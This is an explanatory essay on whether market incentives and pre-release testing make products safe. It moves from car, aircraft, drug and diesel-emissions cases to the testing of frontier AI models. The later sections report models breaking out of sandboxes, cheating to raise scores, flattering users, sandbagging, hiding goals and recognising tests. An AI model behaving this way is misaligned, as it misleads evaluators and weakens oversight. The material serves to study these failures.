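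At the end of that year Tesla was worth more than $1 trillion, so the award came to about 0.02% of its value. Investors may have valued Tesla for reasons unrelated to Autopilot, but it had still paid remarkably little for being aggressive. This is partly because Autopilot legally counts as driver assistance, with a human responsible for the car, so Tesla didn't need the kind of permit that California took away from Cruise. Tesla began testing its own taxis in Austin in June 2025, years after Waymo. That delay may still turn out to be a result of its aggressive approach, but it could also reflect Tesla's decision to rely on cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo uses.

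### Social media and harm that nobody can trace

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where the market failed to make companies careful. The companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and critics blame these systems for addiction, political anger and depression among teenagers. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more heavily on these systems, and regulators were slow to act.

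Harm from cars is easier to trace to the product than harm from social media. If a taxi drags a pedestrian down a street, the taxi clearly caused the injuries, but if a teenager who uses Instagram becomes depressed, the cause could be Instagram, school, family, illness or several of these together. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor add that car makers have had more than a century to develop safety standards, and that in the early decades people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

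In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked some of the company's own research, which suggested that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The company, now called Meta, said that journalists had misrepresented the findings. Its revenue grew by about 40% over the next three years, and the first lawsuits by young users didn't reach trial until 2026. The main result of the research for Facebook was bad publicity, so other companies could easily conclude that it's safer not to study whether their products cause harm.

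| Case | People harmed | How soon the harm showed | Could anyone trace it? | Could a regulator stop the product? | What the company lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | Mainly drivers and passengers | Over about ten years, in scattered crashes | Only after a victim's family sued | It could force a recall, but didn't investigate | More than $2.6 billion, but few customers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | 17 months after the first airline flight | Yes, within weeks | Yes, but only after the second crash | About $20 billion, plus orders |
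| Uber | A pedestrian | At once | Yes | Yes, within days | Its self-driving unit |
| Cruise | A pedestrian | At once | Yes, despite an incomplete report | Yes, within weeks | Its permits, then its taxi business |
| Tesla Autopilot | Customers and other road users | At once | Usually, but drivers share the blame | Mainly through recalls | Little compared with its value |
| Social media | Users, many of them teenagers | Over years | Rarely | Not easily | Some fines and legal costs while revenue grew |

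The two companies that lost their whole self-driving business had caused immediate, easily traced harm in a place where an official could stop them. Frontier AI will probably produce cases of every kind in the table. An agent that deletes a customer's files is like a faulty car, and the customer will complain the same day. A model that makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of criminals is more like social media. A federal agency can't suspend the developer's licence in either case, because frontier developers don't need one.

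### The accidents that didn't happen

Investigators study disasters, but usually not the ones that companies avoided. If a GM engineer saved a hundred lives in 2005 by spending an extra 90 cents on some other part, probably nobody knows, not even the engineer. Suppose investigators study ten disasters and find that in every one somebody at the company knew of the danger. If the companies had also fixed 990 other known dangers, they would have ignored only 1% of the dangers they knew about. The GM and Boeing cases prove that companies sometimes fail to act on a known danger, but they can't show how often this happens.

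The studies of share prices have a similar weakness, because they also start with accidents. If the fear of losing passengers made every airline extremely careful, the few remaining crashes would be mostly bad luck. Passengers would learn little from them, and share prices would barely fall. But share prices would also barely fall if passengers didn't care about safety or didn't know which airlines were safe. A small fall after a crash is therefore weak evidence that reputation doesn't make airlines careful.

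Flying has become very safe, which people who trust companies can cite as evidence. In 2017 nobody in the world died in a commercial passenger jet crash, the first such year of the jet age. Issues in Science and Technology gives part of the credit to the National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency that investigates American crashes and publishes what it learns. Airlines had good reasons to be careful, but they also had regulators and investigators, so the record doesn't show what they would have done without that oversight.

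Better evidence comes from a comparison of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 that included airlines whether or not they had crashed. Those that earned more tended to have fewer accidents the following year. A rise in the profit margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and at least 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest. This fits Klein and Leffler's prediction that a company under financial strain will care less about its reputation, but well-run airlines may simply be both safer and more profitable.

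Small commuter airlines come closest to a test of what regulation adds. They had always had commercial reasons to avoid crashes. In 1978 the FAA introduced stricter rules for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. Their passengers' death rate from 1979 to 1985 was less than half the rate from 1970 to 1978. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents involving equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, problems the new rules addressed.

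## How much safety can a test before release prove?

GM's engineers knew that some of its cars stalled, and a Boeing test pilot had shown in a simulator how dangerously MCAS could malfunction. Other dangers are so rare that a company could test carefully for months and never see them. Such rare dangers limit d, the share of hazardous systems whose danger the tests reveal, even at a company that would withhold any system it knew to be hazardous.

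### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and a tester tries it n times. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be before a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

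n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read that an operation has had no complications. A surgeon who has operated on 60 patients without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

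Suppose that 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot produce nothing dangerous. Under the rule, as many as one conversation in 1,000 could still be dangerous. If the public has 1.2 billion conversations with the chatbot every week, that could mean up to 1.2 million dangerous ones. The table shows how much testing it would take to show that the rate is lower. The figures here and in the table are illustrative.

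| Test conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,200 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

To reach the last row, the developer would have to hold as many test conversations as the public holds in three weeks.

The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance that testing reveals a particular fault. With 3,000 conversations, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations, a 26% chance if it appears once in 10,000, and a 0.3% chance if it appears once in a million. Testing is therefore likely to find common faults, but the one-in-a-million fault would still cause 1,200 failures a week. That would hardly matter if each failure were a rude answer, but would matter a great deal if each were a usable recipe for a pathogen.

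The 1.2 million is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should use everything they know about a risk, because deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions. For example, a hospital that took 5% as the death rate of the surgeon's new operation would keep using an old one that kills 2% of patients, even though the new one may well be safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

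A developer does know more about its chatbot than the result of one test, such as how its earlier models behaved. But the stronger its claim, the more it has to rely on that other knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

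t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the observer can expect only a 50% chance that the program will run for as long again without failing. If we count conversations instead of hours, 3,000 without a failure give a 50% chance of another 3,000, but only about a 1 in 400,000 chance of getting through a week of 1.2 billion conversations without one. Littlewood and Strigini also considered someone who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours. That person must already be almost certain of the conclusion before the test begins.

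### A million years of testing

In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They would have to travel about 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the 2013 death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

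By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the hundred cars.

Less severe harm is much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match that rate. The 56.7 million miles that Waymo's researchers studied were therefore enough to show fewer serious injuries, but they are only about a fifth of the 275 million needed for deaths. Waymo drove many of those miles with paying passengers, so some of this evidence came after release.

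Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that the calculation is right if mileage is the only evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, but developers keep updating their software.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. A common target for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance that the system will fail catastrophically at least once among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

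In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With a single copy running, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear, on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

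Fixing the faults that testers find doesn't solve this problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli looked at, programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. At that pace, removing 23 bugs would have been enough to reach the aviation target, but just finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up early and programmers remove them, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't fully rely on results from before the repair.

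An AI developer can run many copies of a chatbot at once, which makes millions of test conversations practical. But a person or another AI system has to judge whether each answer was dangerous. A judge that doesn't recognise a certain kind of danger will mark answers containing it as safe, however many conversations there are.

A company might instead point to its record, for which Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula. If a method of development has succeeded all n times it was used, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company that had released ten models without a disaster would therefore have about an 8% chance of a disaster with the eleventh. The formula assumes that every release is equally risky, which is doubtful if each new model can do more than the last.

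### When testing differs from use

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. If either assumption is wrong, even a huge number of clean trials may be very weak evidence that the system is safe.

Suppose the 3,000 test conversations consist of 30 requests, each in a hundred slightly different wordings. If the chatbot treats all versions of a request alike, the tester has in effect done only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. Criminals also don't choose their requests at random. If one prompt in a million gets past the chatbot's safeguards, somebody may search for it and post it online, where thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate then depends on what people discover after the release.

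An American company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials, but trials that don't resemble real use can still miss harms. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000 under the rule of three. At that rate, there would be 15,000 cases among five million patients. The rule doesn't cover harm that appears only after years of use, or in patients unlike those in the trial.

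Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (Medical Xpress, 2017). About 32% later had a new safety problem serious enough for the FDA to add its strongest type of warning or issue a safety notice, or for the medicine to leave the market. The first such event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three medicines were withdrawn, so most were apparently still worth using once doctors knew more about the risks.

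The share was higher for cancer drugs that the FDA had approved faster, on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs, though most were additions to the ordinary warnings and the study had no comparison group of normally approved drugs. Of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required studies after approval included a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This may be because researchers found more problems where they looked for them. If so, a product may have few known dangers only because nobody has studied it closely.

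### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. It withdrew the drug in September 2004 because, according to NEJM Clinician, a trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for longer than 18 months than among those who took a placebo. A six-month trial couldn't have shown this difference.

But earlier tests had found some signs of the danger. David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, told the Senate that before the agency approved Vioxx, a Merck study had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack. In 2000, another Merck trial found five times as many heart attacks with high doses of Vioxx as with an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. According to *Failing the Public Health*, the data on heart problems were incomplete, partly because the trial's designers hadn't expected any.

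*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* estimates that the painkiller Vioxx caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham's own study of patient records had produced a more cautious estimate of nearly 28,000. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect Vioxx. About 20 million Americans took the drug. If it harmed 100,000 of them, or one in 200, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people for a similar time would have had about five extra heart attacks, mixed in with those that would have happened anyway.

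Graham complained that the FDA considered a drug safe until somebody was at least 95% certain that it wasn't. Small trials rarely provide that much certainty about a rare harm, so under this standard a company benefits from having little evidence. Under the rule of three, by contrast, a smaller trial leaves room for a higher risk. An AI developer that reports no significant evidence of danger should therefore also report how large a danger its tests could have missed.

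### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to measure car emissions mainly in laboratories, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in millions of diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed.

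Regulators could not have discovered the cars' high emissions by repeating the laboratory test, however many times they ran it. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed them after putting portable instruments in the cars and driving on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its new diesel models. About 11 million cars had the software.

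If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it doesn't recognise provide any information. Suppose it recognises 99% of them. Then only 30 of 3,000 clean trials count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the test sets no upper bound. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model that can tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

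### What aviation and medicine add to testing

Drug companies test a new medicine on progressively larger groups, typically from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands. These trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, and doctors can run them without knowing exactly how the drug works. The same reasoning supports releasing an AI model in stages. If a model has completed n uses without a failure, the rule of three implies that the next n uses should cause no more than about three failures on average. A developer that started with 3,000 clean conversations and doubled the total at each step would pass 1.2 billion after 19 steps. A staged release is safe only if failures become visible before the next step and the world can tolerate a few of them.

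Incident reports can reveal hazards after release. American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and doctors and patients can report side effects to the FDA. People can report a problem without understanding its cause, but they have to suspect the product, which few did with Vioxx. So the FDA doesn't rely only on reports. It can require a company to carry out further studies after approval, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the agency's shift towards collecting evidence over a medicine's whole life.

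A recall doesn't require much understanding of the product either. Merck could withdraw Vioxx while scientists were still arguing about how it caused heart attacks. Repairing a product and putting it back on the market is harder. Boeing had to work out what was wrong with MCAS before the 737 MAX could fly passengers again. But a recall comes too late for the first victims, so it is a poor defence against a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

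Design analysis, by contrast, depends on knowing how the product works. Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing, and American rules require it to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. If the wing holds at that load, it should also hold at lower ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software is different, because it can handle almost every input correctly and still fail on one unusual combination. Programmers can keep a design simple, change it only a little at a time, or prove mathematically that it has certain properties. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

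When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their paper, the guidelines for certifying aircraft software required good development practices but set no numerical limit on software errors, because nobody could verify one with enough confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that analyses that rate accidents as sufficiently improbable are often wrong, and not necessarily because anyone was dishonest. The developer of a frontier model has less to analyse, since the model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that no engineer chose individually.

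Redundancy means having a backup. If two devices each fail on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in a million. MCAS lacked this protection because it relied on a single sensor. Engineers can make physical breakdowns nearly independent by giving each device its own power supply and keeping the devices apart, but these measures don't help if both have the same design mistake.

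In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult, so separate teams get them wrong. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Engineers who rely on redundancy for very high safety therefore need to understand why the parts fail. The same applies to an AI developer that uses one model to monitor another, especially if it trained both on similar data.

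Engineers can also plan for software that is less reliable than its tests suggest. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times the plant needs it. If a reactor has to be safer than that, its designers must add a separate safety system.

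## What do tests of AI models catch, and what do they miss?

Frontier developers now publish detailed accounts of their testing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Overview*, part of an online guide to the card. OpenAI's system cards cover many of the same topics. The table shows what problems each part of routine testing can detect and what usually happens when it detects one.

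| Part of the routine | What it can detect | What a bad result usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Abilities that could do serious harm | Which safeguards the company adds, and who gets access |
| Misuse tests | Dangerous requests that the model fulfils | Refusal training and filters |
| Behaviour tests | Cheating, deception and going beyond permissions | Further training, tighter limits on agents, or a delay |
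| Red-teaming | Weaknesses that nobody listed in advance | The particular weakness, which developers repair |
| Outside testing | Blind spots of the company's own testers | The company's confidence in its results |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only in real use | How fast the company widens access |

### From a test result to a release

Capability evaluations measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing a new one.

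In a test of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, participants had up to 16 hours to work on difficult research tasks with the model. thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model was still below CB-2. thezvi agrees, but he wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision.

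Developers usually still release a model that reaches a threshold, and the threshold determines which safeguards they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1, and Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its highest level, and its High thresholds for biology and for helping to improve AI. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI released the model anyway, with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet, and planned to reserve the less restricted cybersecurity settings for a smaller approved group. The public's safety then depends on how well the safeguards work, so developers have to test those too.

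In misuse tests, testers send requests that a criminal might send and count how often the model helps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic criticised single-question tests. A model may refuse a direct question and then answer it after the user gradually changes the context. Longer test conversations catch some of these failures. In these conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic published both results and released the model.

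Behaviour tests give the model a task and check whether it cheats, lies or exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simulation based on the company's internal use of its programming tool, Codex, and covers alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Outside testers can notice problems that a company's own staff overlook.

In a staged release, a company can vary the safeguards as well as the number of users. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

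### Dangers found in time

Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else. It weakened a sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but Anthropic had already released the two earlier models to vetted customers.

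Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored far higher on many tests than its previous frontier model, and it published the system card without putting the model on general sale. The model was also much safer by most measures. According to *Overview*, it took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, compared with 25% two generations earlier. Prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in something an agent reads, almost never worked, whereas they had previously worked about 20% of the time. Yet *Overview* describes it as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A fall from 25% to 0.8% makes destructive actions about 31 times rarer, but total harm still rises if companies use the agent ten times as much and each mistake does four times the damage.

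A test can lead to precautions without proving a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests also catch new faults in updated models. OpenAI found that users could get past GPT-6.2's safeguards more easily, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. thezvi thinks this partly solved the problem.

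Common faults are easy to find, but some released models still have them. The security company Gray Swan measured how often released models cheat to get a higher score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 test scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A fault that appears more than half the time would almost certainly show up in a couple of dozen suitable trials. Either xAI and Google didn't run such trials, or they considered the results acceptable.

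### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that using these ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

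OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks, and the results looked good. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery.

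The update had good test results, though a few experts felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI released it, completing the rollout on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

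A bigger user trial wouldn't have helped here, even though more clean trials allow a stronger claim about safety under the rule of three. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people enjoy flattery, so a million more users would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. A longer trial might have helped if users had grown tired of the praise. The market was misleading in the same way, at least at first, because the fault made the product more pleasant to use.

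The danger was also already known. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that human ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI could have built a test for this before April 2025. Afterwards it promised to build one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

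### Forecasting rare behaviour

Flattery was common enough for thousands of people to notice within days. A behaviour that appears once in ten million conversations is much harder to find. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from a small test.

Their method uses the fact that a request can be risky even if it has never produced a dangerous answer. From the model's token probabilities, researchers can calculate the chance p of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. They do this for each request in the test and convert the result into a score:

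score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to predict rare floods, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the rarity of requests that score that high. Researchers can then extend the line to estimate the highest scores among a much larger number of requests.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Someone who tried each request once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. But on the extended line, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has about a 1 in 460 chance, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15.

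Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping users make dangerous chemicals and trying to gain power, then checked the forecasts against sets of requests up to a thousand times larger than the original test. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but without forecasts, testers can often report only that they did not see the behaviour.

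The method assumes that the public will send the same mix of requests as the testers. That assumption is reasonable for accidents in ordinary use, but much less so for criminals who search for requests that work. Researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for. OpenAI wasn't looking for flattery, so the method would not have forecast it.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may fail a test because it can't do the task or because the testers used the wrong instructions or tools. The second problem, called under-elicitation, makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that better prompts, tools and other improvements after a model's main training often raised its scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually for less than 1% of the cost. A model that is just below a threshold in the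 laboratory may therefore cross it after customers have spent a few months building tools around it.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested one remedy in 2024. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then checked whether other researchers could recover the hidden ability without it. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it. Developers can use the same technique to check for abilities a model isn't showing, if someone can supply good examples.

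Testers can also disagree about the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's main biological tests, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging, but the groups may simply have measured different skills. Either way, a company that looked only at its own result would have underestimated the uncertainty about the model's biological capabilities.

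### Tests that models have outgrown

A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability for the results to be informative. The company surveyed 16 employees instead, and none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinions were probably well informed, but they worked for the company that was releasing the model.

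Developers can write harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological evaluations for its High and Critical thresholds, so a model that passes the easier set still faces the harder one. But in cybersecurity, GPT-6.2 Astra is already at Critical, and thezvi points out that OpenAI has no higher level to test for.

Measurements can also be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic classified Opus 5.5, it considered whether AI had doubled the pace of its development, and said its internal measures didn't show this. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate was for a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, but thezvi thinks the two models are close enough that Anthropic couldn't confidently place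 Mythos 5.2 below the threshold.

### When a model recognises a test

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

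Some models say they suspect they are being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated behaviour tests. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were voicing this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of suspicion than GPT-6 Astra. Models may recognise tests more often than these results show, since they can do so without saying it.

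How much this matters depends on how the model reacts. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate v otherwise, testers will measure

m = (1 − a)v

where a is the share of tests it recognises. If a is 13%, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.15%, which is hardly worth correcting. If a is 90%, the true rate is 10%. In the sandbox tests, the rate fell from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement only if it restrained the newer model in about 85% of the cases where it would otherwise have broken out. That seems a lot, so some of the improvement is probably real.

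Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Their beliefs about that purpose may help explain this. For instance, a model might ignore a warning if it assumes the testers only want to see whether it can solve the problem.

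OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. So even though the measured rates were off, the tests could still help a company judge whether its new model is safer than the old one. They are less helpful for deciding whether the new model is safe enough, because that depends on the actual rate.

### Would a dangerous system fail in a small job first?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to rely on more than laboratory tests. They argue that organisations give a new system important work only after it has done well in less critical jobs, and that a system which takes orders too literally or lacks common sense would fail in those jobs.

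Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports them. Before letting its staff use the model as an agent, the company tested the model's alignment for 24 hours, running about a dozen assessments in parallel. *Section 4a*, from the same online guide, reports that these assessments found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviour. That behaviour appeared later, while Anthropic was monitoring its employees' limited use of the model for real work.

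Some flaws might appear only in important jobs, because minor jobs give a system no opportunity or reason to misbehave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. Half of that chance comes from flaws that minor jobs would reveal 95% of the time, and the other half from flaws that only an important job would reveal. After a clean record in minor jobs, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5.5%. A longer clean record in minor jobs can't lower it below about 5.3%.

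The record may also come from using an older system. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. A hospital that spent a year trying out a model in its billing department would have to decide how much of that experience still applied to the current version.

Users can also give a chatbot more important work without anyone's approval. Within days of OpenAI releasing the GPT-4o update, some people were using ChatGPT to correct their spelling and others were asking it about their medication. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to a bank or a power company that controls what its systems may do, and poorly to a general-purpose product that reaches hundreds of millions of people at once.

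### Can a company trust a clean result?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks the testing is fundamentally flawed. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he concedes that no released model has caused a societal-scale disaster, but he believes this is mostly because the models haven't been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

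He argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and notes that people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. Anthropic has since made similar discoveries about model behaviour. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents also show that testing a model can itself do harm.

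Häggström's more original objection is that the procedure is circular. Test results can be trusted only if the model lacks the ability or inclination to deceive its testers, but the company relies on those same tests to establish this. He writes that this circularity, strictly speaking, makes the whole procedure useless.

That goes too far, because a failed test reveals a problem whether or not the model can deceive. Mythos 5's 39% escape rate is alarming however honest the model was. His objection does apply to tests that models pass, and it gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests. Companies can weaken it with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as comparisons with real use.

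AI can also help with testing. OpenAI searches for situations in which a model misbehaves using AI agents, which can try far more situations than human testers can. In July 2025, Anthropic described agents that investigated a model with a deliberately planted hidden goal. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%, which still meant missing the goal more than half the time.

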